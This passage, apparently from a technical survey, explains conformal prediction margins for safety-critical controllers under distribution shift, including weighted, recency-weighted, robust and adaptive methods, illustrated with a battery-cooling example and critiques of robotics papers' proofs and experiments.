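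To see why this works, suppose we see all n + 1 records without knowing which is the new one. If nothing has changed, each record is equally likely to be new. After a shift, the probability that record i is new is proportional to its deployment density times the calibration densities of all the others. That product is w(xᵢ) times a factor that is the same for every record, so the probability is pᵢ. The new score is therefore a random draw from the weighted list, and it lies at or below the list's 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. As in the unweighted proof, moving the new score's weight to infinity cannot lower that quantile, so the bound still holds.

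In the earlier battery example, errors are spread evenly up to 1 °C in ordinary driving and range from 3 to 5 °C on hot climbs. Climbs made up 8% of the calibration data. If they make up 40% of driving in the new country, the old margin of 0.98 °C covers only about 59% of intervals. The total variation distance is 0.32, so the basic bound guarantees 58% coverage, just below the actual figure.

A climb now has weight 0.40/0.08 = 5, and an ordinary interval has weight 0.60/0.92, or about 0.65. With plenty of data, the weighted margin is 4.5 °C. It covers all ordinary intervals and three quarters of the climbs, which is 90% overall.

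Weighting makes the margin less reliable. Tibshirani and colleagues quote a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size: the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For a set of 100 intervals with eight climbs, the effective sample size is about 42. The margin is the seventh smallest of only eight climb errors.

If climbs had been only 1% of the calibration data, each would have a weight of 40. With 100 records, one of them a climb, a new climb would put 40/140, or 29%, of the total weight at infinity, so the margin on every climb would be infinite. Reweighting can only change the proportions of conditions that the calibration distribution contains. If that distribution had contained no climbs, the ratio would not exist.

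Weighting also can't correct for a change in the errors the network makes on the same inputs. If a worn pump makes the pack run hotter than the network expects at the same load, weather and flow setting, the inputs look normal and all the weights stay at 1. The engineer has to decide whether a shift is of this kind, and can't tell from the inputs alone.

The ratio is rarely known. Engineers can estimate it without measuring new outcomes, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. This requires many inputs from the new conditions and gets harder as the inputs become more complex. According to Prinster and colleagues, the difficulty of evaluating such quantities in high dimensions has limited the practical use of conformal prediction under distribution shift. Barber and colleagues note that the weighted method has no coverage guarantee when the weights describe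 a shift that did not happen.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target and 5,000 random splits. Without a shift, the ordinary method covered 90.2% of cases on average. When they resampled the test data to create a shift with a known ratio, its coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting by that ratio raised average coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more across splits. This confirms the theorem when its assumptions hold, but a controller would have to estimate the ratio.

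### Giving more weight to recent data

A pump wears gradually, so its latest errors predict the next one better than errors from two years ago do. Barber and colleagues give each calibration score a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen before the data are seen. A common choice is wᵢ = ρ^(n+1−i) with ρ slightly below 1, which gives older scores less weight. The new case's unknown score is treated as infinite and given weight 1, and the margin is again the weighted quantile.

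These weights make no attempt to reproduce the new distribution. Instead, the theorem states how much coverage can be lost:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the scores and their joint distribution after the new score and score i are swapped. If the scores are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds, whatever the weights. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

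The engineer can't put a number on this loss without an assumption, because it depends on the unknown distribution of the case the controller is about to face. Barber and colleagues work out two examples for the weights above.

- If the distribution drifts by at most ε per interval, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, that is 2%.
- If the distribution changed abruptly k intervals ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99 it is 37% after 100 intervals and 5% after 300, which is 25 hours of driving.

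A smaller ρ discounts old data faster but leaves less total weight. The weights sum to at most ρ/(1 − ρ), and the margin is infinite unless they sum to at least (1 − α)/α, so ρ must be larger than 1 − α. The bound for steady drift therefore always exceeds 2ε/α. To keep this bound on the loss below α, the drift per interval must be under α²/2. This limit is again tighter for stricter targets, at 0.5% for α = 0.1 and 0.005% for α = 0.01.

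Barber and colleagues argue that users need only a rough idea of the drift to choose sensible weights. That is enough for choosing weights, but a safety case that includes a probability also needs a value for ε. They also state that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case comes from a distribution unlike anything in the data. For example, a margin calibrated on autumn drives is not guaranteed to hold on the first freezing morning of the year. Records from last January would be more useful, and the engineer can give them more weight if the weighting rule is fixed in advance.

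Barber and colleagues tested recency weights on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, with ρ = 0.99 and a 90% target. Unweighted conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes, with a long stretch of poor coverage in the middle of the period. The weights raised coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When they also fitted the prediction model with more weight on recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the unweighted ones. When they shuffled the records randomly to remove any drift, all three methods covered about 90%. Updating the model may therefore help an engineer as much as updating the margin does.

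### Recency weights in a tightened constraint

In *Uncertainty Quantification and Robustification of Model-based Controllers using Conformal Prediction*, Chee, Silva and colleagues (2024) applied recency weighting to constraint tightening. They keep the 150 most recent one-step prediction errors and use a weighted quantile for each state variable to tighten the constraints. A separate planner computes a long-horizon reference path under these constraints, and the existing controller follows it.

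Chee and colleagues' guarantee for a single step follows from Barber and colleagues' theorem, but their extension to N steps does not. They claim that a whole predicted trajectory stays within the one-step margin q with probability at least 1 − Nδ, where δ is α plus the loss from the shift. Their proof applies the one-step result N times, each time starting from the true previous state. But the planner predicts each state from its own previous prediction, so one-step errors compound and can soon exceed q. Chee and colleagues say that they don't propagate the uncertainty along the horizon, to make it easier to find a plan, and that they rely on the controller to track the path closely.

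Even if the N-step result were correct, it would guarantee little in the paper's experiments. For a simulated quadrotor, N = 50 and α = 0.02, so Nα = 1 and the guaranteed probability is zero even without a shift. For a cart balancing a pole, N = 25 and α = 0.01, so the guaranteed probability is at most 75%.

The tightening formula also has a sign error. It reads

aᵀx ≤ b − aᵀe,

where e lists the margins of the state variables, but the correct term is |a|ᵀe. The two agree for an upper limit. A lower limit has a negative weight, and there the printed formula loosens the constraint. The pole's angle had to stay between −1.7° and 1.7°. With a margin of 0.3°, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.4° and a lower limit of −2.0°. The proof multiplies an inequality by the constraint matrix, which is valid only if the matrix has no negative entries.

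In 30 simulated runs the pole stayed within both limits, so the software may well use the correct signs. Chee and colleagues also doubled the margins for this test. The comparison controller, which had no constraints, broke the limits in some runs. A more informative comparison put the tightened constraints directly into the short-horizon controller, which found a plan throughout the run in only 2 of 30 runs. With the separate long-horizon planner, all 30 runs succeeded.

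The experiment is good evidence for the longer horizon, but it hardly tests the recency weights, because the noise level and the mismatch between model and cart (a mass of 1 kg instead of 1.5 kg) stayed the same throughout. The margin also took effect only after 15 seconds, when the controller had collected 150 errors.

### Planning beyond the training data

*Safety Beyond the Training Data*, by Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, weights calibration cases by distance instead of age. A case at distance dᵢ from the planned state and input has weight ρ^(dᵢ), and the weighted quantile sets the size of an error ellipsoid. Unlike Chee and colleagues' planner, this one propagates errors along the horizon, by computing tubes around its path that contain their accumulated effect. It chooses the path and the feedback corrections together.

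The loss of coverage again depends on unknown distances between distributions. The paper assumes that they grow at most in proportion to the distance between states, with a constant ε, which makes the loss at most

2ε(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Nobody measures ε, so the bound shows what makes coverage better or worse but does not give a numerical guarantee. The simulated dynamics are deterministic, so each state and input has exactly one error, and the total variation distance between two different fixed numbers is 1, however close they are. Taken literally, the assumption therefore fails wherever neighbouring scores differ even slightly. A limit on how fast the size of the error can change would suit such a system better.

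With α = 0.1/15 at each of the horizon's 15 steps, the margin is finite only where the calibration weights add up to at least 149. When the controller plans repeatedly, the bound is the sum of the failure probabilities for the first step of each plan. Even without any shift, it reaches 10% after 15 plans and 100% after 150.

In one test, the model learned to drive a simulated car in one region and then drove in another, where an effect it had never seen steered the car toward an obstacle. At first the prediction errors lay outside the ellipsoid. They moved back inside as the controller added new observations to its calibration set. This happened faster when the original set was small, because the new observations then made up a larger share of the data. The car reached its goal reliably, but the margin was invalid when the car entered unfamiliar conditions and most needed it.

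Two further tests compared success rates:

| Simulated task, 10 runs each | No margin | Constant ball-shaped margin | State-dependent ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crossing an unfamiliar region | 8 successes | 9 | 10 |
| Quadcopter passing an unfamiliar region | 4 successes | not reported | 8 |

The constant margin is adapted from Chee and colleagues' method. One of the two quadcopter failures with the ellipsoid was a numerical problem that did not end in a collision. The differences are in the expected direction, but with ten runs each, chance could explain all of them. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

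### A margin for every distribution within a radius

If the engineer doesn't know how conditions will change but can bound the size of the change, a single margin can cover every change within that bound. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced this form of conformal prediction. It measures the change from the calibration distribution P to the deployment distribution Q by an f-divergence, which is the average of f(Q/P) over P, where Q/P is the ratio of their densities and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give different measures.

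Suppose a margin covers a fraction β of scores under P. Its lowest possible coverage under any Q within radius r is

g(β) = the smallest z for which β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ r.

The engineer picks the quantile level β so that g(β) is at least 1 − α, with a small correction for the size of the calibration set. When f(z) = ½|z − 1|, the divergence is the total variation distance, and the left side simplifies to |β − z|. Then g(β) = max(β − r, 0), so the required level is 1 − α + r, as in the table above.

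The result for strict targets depends on the divergence. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses f(z) = z ln z. With a KL radius of 0.05, the required level is about 0.969 for α = 0.1 and 0.999975 for α = 0.01. The second level takes about 40,000 scores, but it is achievable because a finite KL radius rules out wholly new conditions. The KL divergence is infinite if deployment can produce scores that calibration never could. An engineer who chooses it to get a finite margin is therefore making a strong assumption about deployment.

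*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies the method to monitors that predict whether a running system will break its specification. It assumes a limit on how much the distribution of whole trajectories shifts, and the same limit holds for the scores computed from them. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the same argument for specifications that also involve space.

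Using a single radius for all kinds of change can make the margin larger than necessary. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats a shift in the inputs separately from a change in the errors. Suppose the car in the mountainous country also has a slightly worn pump. A single total variation radius covering both changes would have to exceed 0.3, so no finite margin could guarantee 90% coverage. If the engineer first reweights the calibration data for the extra climbs and then allows a radius of 0.03 for wear, the weighted quantile level is 0.93 and the margin rises only from 4.5 °C to 4.65 °C.

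However, total variation is a poor measure of the shift caused by wear because it ignores how far the scores move. If all the errors lay within 0.01 °C of each other and wear raised each by 0.02 °C, the distance would be 1, although a margin 0.02 °C larger would be enough. *When Environments Shift* describes the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every score to move by up to d and, separately, a fraction ε of scores to change arbitrarily. The margin is then the quantile at level 1 − α + ε, plus d. If wear adds at most 0.5 °C to any error and 5% of drives are unfamiliar, the battery's quantile is 2.3 °C and its margin is 2.3 + 0.5 = 2.8 °C.

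All of these guarantees depend on a radius that calibration data can't supply. Cauchois and colleagues estimate the size of future shifts from data, which assumes that they will resemble past ones. If the engineer already has a few hundred scores from the new conditions, it is simpler to calibrate on those. A robust quantile is most useful when such scores are scarce or the change hasn't happened yet, and the radius is then mostly an engineering judgement.

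### Generating scores for conditions that can be observed

*When Environments Shift*, by Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, tries to keep the radius small by generating calibration scores for the current conditions. It assumes that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, describes the change in conditions. A diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, learns how the prediction errors depend on that quantity. During operation, the controller measures the quantity, uses the model to generate new scores and computes a robust quantile from them. The radius then only has to cover the difference between generated and real scores, not the whole change in the environment.

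In simulation, a vehicle drove along a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. Ten environments differed in how far those agents drifted sideways, and the vehicle measured their average sideways speed at the start. The diffusion model trained on five of the environments. Rahaman and colleagues compared four margins, with a target of 90%:

1. A margin from old data, as in Lindemann and colleagues' original planner, often led to collisions when the vehicle planned only once.
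2. Generated scores without a robust correction also led to some collisions.
3. Generated scores with a radius estimated from test data met the coverage target and gave nearly perfect safety in all ten environments.
4. Generated scores with a radius calculated from the diffusion model's error on a small set of held-out data did equally well.

Replanning prevented many of the collisions even where coverage was poor. Four of the five unseen environments lay between training environments, so the experiment mainly tested interpolation.

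The guarantee for the fourth margin has a gap because the calculation bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, while the robust correction requires a bound on the largest distance that any score moves. The 2-Wasserstein distance is roughly the root-mean-square distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. If 1% of scores move by 10 units and the rest don't move, the 2-Wasserstein distance is 1, but the largest distance is 10.

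If the root-mean-square distance is at most r, then by Chebyshev's inequality at most a fraction (r/d)² of scores move by more than d. The engineer can therefore close the gap by adding d to the margin and raising the quantile level by (r/d)². Keeping that increase to five percentage points requires a d of about 4.5r, whereas the paper adds r. The good results in simulation are still real, but they don't follow from the theorem.

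The method also slows planning, from about 42 milliseconds per step to as much as half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated scores. Rahaman and colleagues consider that fast enough given a limit of one second. But the simulated vehicle moves in steps of an eighth of a second, so a controller that generates new scores at every step might not keep up. If the measured quantity changes slowly, the controller could generate them less often.

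## Can the margin be corrected during operation?

To allow for distribution shift, the engineer has to bound or model the change before the car goes on sale. Once the car is driving, the controller can compare the pack's actual temperature with the prediction at the end of every five-minute interval. If errors keep exceeding a 90% margin in three intervals out of ten, the margin is too small, whether the cause is weather, wear or the controller's own behaviour.

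Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into a simple rule. Recency weights change how much each old score counts. Adaptive conformal inference instead changes the level of the quantile. Let α(t) be the working level at step t, so that the margin is the quantile at level 1 − α(t). After each step, the controller updates it:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

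Here α is the target miss rate, and err(t) is 1 if the error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). The step size γ is unrelated to the γ in barrier conditions.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, so the level has no net change only if a tenth of the steps are misses.

The table shows the rule applied over half an hour in a car whose coolant pump has begun to wear. The margins come from the 99 battery scores used earlier.

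| Interval | Working level | Margin | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.8 °C | 2.4 °C | miss |
| 2 | 0.091 | 1.9 °C | 2.2 °C | miss |
| 3 | 0.082 | 2.0 °C | 1.1 °C | hit |
| 4 | 0.083 | 2.0 °C | 2.6 °C | miss |
| 5 | 0.074 | 2.1 °C | 1.7 °C | hit |
| 6 | 0.075 | 2.1 °C | 0.9 °C | hit |

Three misses in six intervals raised the margin by only 0.3 °C. A larger γ would make the margin react faster. Most controllers also add each new error to the calibration scores, so the scores adapt too.

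Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the daily volatility of share prices, with a 90% target and γ = 0.005. During the 2008 financial crisis, a quantile at a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version stayed near 90%. The adaptive version also did well on the other 11 stocks. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, about two years, which can hide a bad month because twenty misses in a row change the average by less than four percentage points.

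### Why the frequency of misses comes out right

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the working level can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the quantile level is above 1 and the margin is infinite. No error can exceed an infinite margin, so the next step is a hit and the working level rises. If the working level goes above 1, the margin is minus infinity, so the next step is a miss and the working level falls. Each step changes the working level by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

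The second step adds up the updates. If M of the first T steps are misses, then

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − M),

which rearranges to

M/T − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

Because α(T+1) lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the size of the right-hand side is at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

For α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this bound is 91/T. The share of misses is therefore within 0.091 of the target after 1,000 steps, or about 83 hours of driving, and within 0.0091 after 10,000 steps.

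Most of that allowance is for having too few misses, which is wasteful but safe. In the dangerous direction, α(T+1) can't be lower than −γ, so

M ≤ αT + (α(1) + γ)/γ = 0.1T + 11.

The car's total misses since the start can therefore never exceed its allowance by more than 11. After 1,000 intervals, it will have had at most 111 misses.

This proof makes no assumption about where the errors come from. They can drift, jump or depend on the controller's own actions, so policy-induced shift doesn't invalidate the result. But the result applies to the whole history, not to any particular step, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as a weaker guarantee, in which coverage holds on average over the stream of data.

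### What a correct frequency can hide

A controller could satisfy the bound without using any data by setting the margin to infinity in nine of every ten intervals and to minus infinity in the tenth. This gives exactly 10% misses and no useful protection.

The adaptive rule can do nearly the same thing. In the earlier counterexample, in which the margin drives the machine out of its safe set, every finite margin taken from the calibration runs is too small for the errors it causes. If the engineer applied the rule from run to run, the margin would eventually be infinite in about nine runs out of ten and too small in the rest. The margin would miss at the intended rate, but the controller would have no valid action in most runs and would leave the safe set in the others.

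A large step size has a similar effect. With γ = 1, the bound shrinks from 91/T to 1.9/T, but a single miss takes the working level from 0.1 to −0.8, and the margin is infinite for the next nine steps. Gibbs and Candès warn that large step sizes make the margin swing between too large and too small. Their analysis suggests a step size proportional to the square root of how much the ideal level changes per step, but an engineer will rarely know how much it changes.

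Misses can also come in clusters, because the rule corrects the margin only after a miss. Suppose the car starts up a mountain with a level of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, and every error exceeds its margin. Twelve misses lower the level to −0.008, which makes the margin infinite for any number of scores. With only 99 scores, it takes eleven misses, during which the car drives for 55 minutes with too small a margin.

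At that point no coolant flow satisfies the tightened constraint. The margin stays infinite for nine intervals (45 minutes), until enough hits have raised the level to 0.01. The rule counts each of these intervals as a hit even if the pack overheats, because it compares the error with the margin and does not check the 45 °C limit.

A long easy period can make the next cluster of misses worse. If mild weather has raised the working level to 0.5, the first hot day could bring more than 50 misses in a row, over four hours of driving, before the margin becomes infinite. These misses would still satisfy the bound, because the car had fewer misses than its allowance beforehand.

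Strict targets again cause the most trouble. For α = 0.001 and γ = 0.01, one miss when the level is at its target makes the margin infinite for about 900 intervals, or 75 hours. With γ = 0.0001, one miss no longer does this, but the rule reacts more slowly and takes about ten misses to make the margin infinite. The bound still permits 11 misses above the allowance, as many as the target permits in 11,000 intervals.

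### Planning around a flying frisbee

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) applied the rule to motion planning in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*. The pedestrian planner by Lindemann and colleagues required a set of recorded runs and moving agents that don't react to the robot. Dixit and colleagues aimed to remove both requirements. Their planner collects its scores only from the current run.

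An MPC planner needs a margin for each step of its horizon, but it can't check a three-step-ahead prediction until three steps later. Dixit and colleagues therefore update the three-step margin by comparing the obstacle's current position with the prediction made three steps ago. Each prediction distance has its own working level and scores. The planner tightens its constraints with these margins as before.

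The safety theorem depends only on the one-step margins. The probability of satisfying the constraint, averaged over T steps, is at least 1 − α − (α(1) + γ)/(γT). The last term is the same one-sided excess as in the battery example. The theorem assumes that the planner finds a plan at every step, which is impossible when the margin is infinite.

To avoid infinite margins, Dixit and colleagues cap the margin at the largest error that is physically possible, given how fast an obstacle can accelerate. This is sound if errors can never exceed the cap. But they also keep the working level between 0 and 1, which weakens the proof. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and several thousand scores, a miss at level 0.001 should lower the level to −0.008 and hold the margin at its cap for nine steps. If the level only drops to 0, the margin falls below the cap after one step, and in the worst case every second step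 could be a miss. Storing the negative level and capping only the margin fixes this.

In tests, a simulated drone used the planner to dodge a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each target. The drone ran several step sizes in parallel, favoured those that had recently given the best coverage, and kept the last 30 measurements.

| Method, target α = 0.05 | Feasible | Avoided the frisbee when feasible | Average smallest distance |
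|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal margin | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
| Margin from resampled errors | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
| Gaussian margin from a Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |

The adaptive margin let the drone pass much closer without being hit, but it also left the drone without a plan more often than the other margins did. This happened in almost a fifth of cases, violating the theorem's main assumption. Dixit and colleagues attribute the missing plans to sudden jumps in the margin when the step size is too large, and they suggest adding a backup controller.

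In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) use the same margins for a robot that doesn't know its own position exactly. A "shield" considers every position the robot might be in and removes any action that could bring the robot too close to a pedestrian's predicted position. They replayed recorded paths of up to 200 real pedestrians and ran each setting 100 times. Against a target of 95%, the robot kept its distance 95.1% to 98.8% of the time with the full shield, 93.1% to 96.9% with a shield that had no margin, and 87.2% to 94.4% without a shield.

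The adaptive rule probably contributed little to these results. With 30 scores, the margin equals the largest recent error as long as the working level stays between about 0.032 and 0.065. Sheng and colleagues use a step size of 0.0008, so it takes 24 straight misses or more than 360 straight hits to move the level from 0.05 out of that range. Nearly all the adaptation must have come from replacing old scores with new ones.

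### Barrier conditions with an adaptive margin

For a control barrier function, the controller applies the rule to errors in the barrier condition. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2024) uses the difference between the condition's predicted and actual values as the score, then requires the predicted value to be at least the margin. In simulations with up to 30 robots, repeated with 20 random seeds, the robots collided under the ordinary barrier condition but not with the adaptive margin.

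The paper averages its guarantee over the planning horizon, but the T in the original theorem counts updates during operation. Most of the simulations use a horizon of eight steps, for which the excess would be at least 12.5 percentage points for any step size. The 2026 controller with asymmetric intervals by Zhou and colleagues correctly averages over the whole run.

Both papers include tests with a "time-varying" disturbance. At every step, the simulator picks at random between a Gaussian and a uniform distribution. The disturbance therefore follows the same mixture throughout, so these tests don't include the lasting change that the rule was designed to handle. An ordinary conformal margin might have performed just as well in them.

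*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* gives the rule more to do, because the controller refits its model after every training episode and the errors change as a result. The initial models were wrong on purpose. The one for a cart balancing a pole assumed a cart mass of 1.5 instead of 1.0, and the one for a quadrotor assumed too low a mass and no wind. Each figure is the share of 100 experiments in which the machine stayed in its safe set through all training episodes:

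| Controller | Cart and pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, no barrier condition | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier condition without a margin | 19% | 0% |
| Barrier condition with an adaptive margin | 100% | 98% |

The paper compares these rates with its target of α = 0.02, but that target limits the share of steps at which the error exceeds the margin. For the rates, an experiment counts as safe only if no step in any episode leaves the safe set, a condition the theorem does not cover. The margin clearly works in these simulations, though the violations it prevented were mostly small.

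### Handing control to a backup policy

A machine with a backup policy can switch to it when the margin becomes infinite, so it doesn't need a plan. The controller in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) works this way. A task policy proposes each action, and a learned function estimates how far the machine would stay from obstacles if it took that action and afterwards did everything possible to avoid them. If the estimate is too low, a safety filter switches to the backup policy, which picks the action with the highest estimate.

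Existing filters switch to a backup policy at a fixed threshold. Huriot and colleagues add an adaptive margin to that threshold. After each step, the filter recomputes the safety value using the new camera image. The score is the amount by which the earlier estimate was too high. Repeated misses raise the threshold until the margin is infinite and the backup policy takes over.

The guarantee covers the learned safety value, not actual safety. The filter compares one of the network's outputs with a later one. If the network misses an obstacle in every image, the two outputs agree, the scores are zero and nothing triggers the filter. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft, and they don't assume that the backup policy is safe.

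They also state that, in the long run, at least a share 1 − α of the steps under the task policy will satisfy the constraint. The proof supports this only for all steps together, including those under the backup policy. As with the drone that flies only solvable missions, the misses may be concentrated in the steps under the task policy. In one test the backup policy acted in 463 of 1,000 steps. With that split and α = 0.1, the long-run bound on the miss rate under the task policy is about 19%, because all the misses could fall in the other 537 steps.

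That test used a simulated car that had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. These are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Policy | Steps with an unsafe learned value | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

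The adaptive filter reduced unsafe steps by a factor of up to seven while using the backup policy only slightly more. But both filters kept the car from reaching most of its goals. The first column is a count of low values of the learned function, not of collisions.

In a simpler test, a car trained at constant speed faced random changes in speed and steering. With α = 0.2 and runs of about 600 steps, the number of unsafe steps per run fell from 3.4 to 2.4 when both varied, and from 4.8 to 1.7 when only steering varied.

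### Adjusting the controller's caution directly

All these controllers enlarge the margin after a large prediction error, even if the machine stayed well within its limits. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, leave out the prediction error and update the controller's caution from the outcome itself:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − loss(t)).

Here λ sets how aggressively the controller acts, η is a step size, ε is the average loss the designer will accept, and each loss lies between 0 and 1. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the update has the same form as in adaptive conformal inference.

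For the battery, λ can be the planned temperature limit, and the loss can be 1 if the pack exceeds 45 °C and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.5 °C, the planned limit drops by 0.45 °C after each interval in which the pack overheats and rises by 0.05 °C after each interval in which it doesn't.

A prediction's margin can always be made infinite, but a controller may have no perfectly safe action. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore require the controller to be "eventually safe", meaning that there is a level λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. For example, if a pack with a planned limit of 38 °C or less overheats at most once in any ten consecutive intervals, then λ_safe is 38 °C and K is 10.

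The proof resembles the earlier one. Adding up the updates gives

average loss over t steps = ε + (λ(1) − λ(t+1)) / (ηt).

If λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the losses over those steps are low enough that it ends no lower than it began. It can therefore never fall below λ_safe − Kη, and

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

Starting from 43.2 °C, the battery overheats in at most 0.1t + 20.4 of the first t intervals, or 120 of the first 1,000. This bounds the overheating itself, which is what the driver cares about. But it depends on the claim about 38 °C, which has to come from knowledge of the battery, not statistics.

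The rule also keeps raising the planned limit as long as the pack stays cool, so overheating tends to reach the full allowance of about a tenth of intervals. A conformal margin with the same α would usually cause far fewer violations, because many of its misses do no harm. The designer should therefore set ε to a failure rate acceptable in practice, and can also cap λ at 45 °C without weakening the bound.

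Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a recording of pedestrians crossing a busy area. λ determined how strongly the robot avoided people.

| Planner | Time to goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 8.6 s | yes |
| Adaptive conformal inference, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | yes, with all three |
| Conformal decision theory, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | no |
| Conformal decision theory, smallest step size | 20.0 s | yes |
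| Maximum avoidance | never arrived | no |

With adaptive conformal inference, one bad prediction about a distant pedestrian could enlarge all the margins until the robot had to stop, and pedestrians then sometimes walked into it. Their movements were replayed from recordings, so they couldn't step around the stationary robot as real pedestrians probably would have. The comparison also covers only one scene.

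The loss in this test was the negative distance to the nearest person, with a target of 2 m, so the theorem guarantees only that the average distance won't fall much below 2 m. A robot that stays 3 m away for nine steps and hits someone on the tenth averages 2.7 m, which still meets the target. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) combines the same update with control barrier functions for several robots, and also bounds an average loss.

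### Machines that can afford a miss

Defenders of these methods argue that an average is often the right thing to guarantee. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot that picks items off a conveyor belt. A faster belt brings more items but also more failed grasps, and the operator accepts failures in 5% of attempts. A failed grasp loses one item and doesn't affect the next attempt, so the operator cares about the total. Over 1,000 simulations, the average failure rate stayed within 5%, and the robot did as well as one given the best speed for that failure rate in advance.

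The battery is similar as long as the overshoots are small. Five minutes at 46 °C ages the cells slightly, and the damage depends mostly on how much time the pack spends above the limit over several years. A bound on the long-run frequency of overshoots limits that time, and it remains valid when the pump wears or the seasons change.

A backup policy can make more misses recoverable. Huriot and colleagues point out that the backup policy may still steer the car clear of a collision when the safety value is low. They also suggest carrying the adapted threshold from one task to the next when the source of error stays the same, so that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones.

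The argument fails if one miss can end the run. Even 10,000 safe intervals can't make up for a car hitting a pedestrian in its first hour, or for an overshoot that sets the battery pack on fire.

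## What has been shown on real machines and in particular industries?

Most of the experiments described so far were simulations, where engineers can ensure that calibration and test runs come from the same distribution. Real machines add sensor errors, delays and conditions that the simulator did not include. Two robot studies and one study of an occupied building have tested conformal methods under real conditions.

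### A walking robot in a room full of chairs

In *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024), a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal in an 8 m by 8 m room without hitting the chairs. A pre-trained neural network turns the robot's sensor data into three-dimensional boxes around the chairs. If a box is too small or in the wrong place, the planner treats part of a chair as free floor.

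The score for a room is the smallest distance by which every box must grow on each side to cover all the chairs from every position the robot might occupy. The robot then enlarges every box it sees by the conformal quantile of these scores, which tightens a constraint. Taking the worst case over positions deals with policy-induced shift, because the bound holds whichever route the planner picks. Nobody can check infinitely many positions, so Dixit and colleagues use a fixed sample and suggest that the planner use the same one.

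They calibrated in simulated rooms, giving 400 as a typical number, and aimed for 85% safety with 99% confidence in the calibration. The quantile was 0.73 m. Enlarging each box by that much on every side makes a chair half a metre wide block almost 2 m of floor in each direction, and eight such chairs could block nearly half the room. The robot can still get through because it combines its views. If the enlarged boxes cover a chair from every position, the chair must lie where they overlap, and that overlap shrinks quickly as the robot moves.

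In the hardware test, the robot ran in 30 layouts of four to eight chairs and avoided collisions in 90% of them. A second version, which averaged errors over positions instead of taking the worst case, had a margin of only 0.02 m. It misclassified part of a chair as free space in every layout and collided in half of them.

Twenty-seven safe runs out of 30 are consistent with a true rate from about 74% to 98%, so the test can't confirm the 85% target. The comparison between the two margins is much more convincing because both were tested on the same layouts. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the real room, because the calibration rooms were simulated. Still, the margin calibrated in simulation worked well enough around real chairs at this modest target. The chairs stood still, as the method assumes.

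### A quadcopter that learns from a person's warnings

In the second robot study, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* by Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, the suspect region surrounds states in which a person judged the robot unsafe. The quantile sets the threshold of an alarm, which is triggered if any state in the quadcopter's current plan falls inside the region. A backup controller then takes over and steers toward the nearest recorded safe flight. Only the backup controller treats the region as an obstacle.

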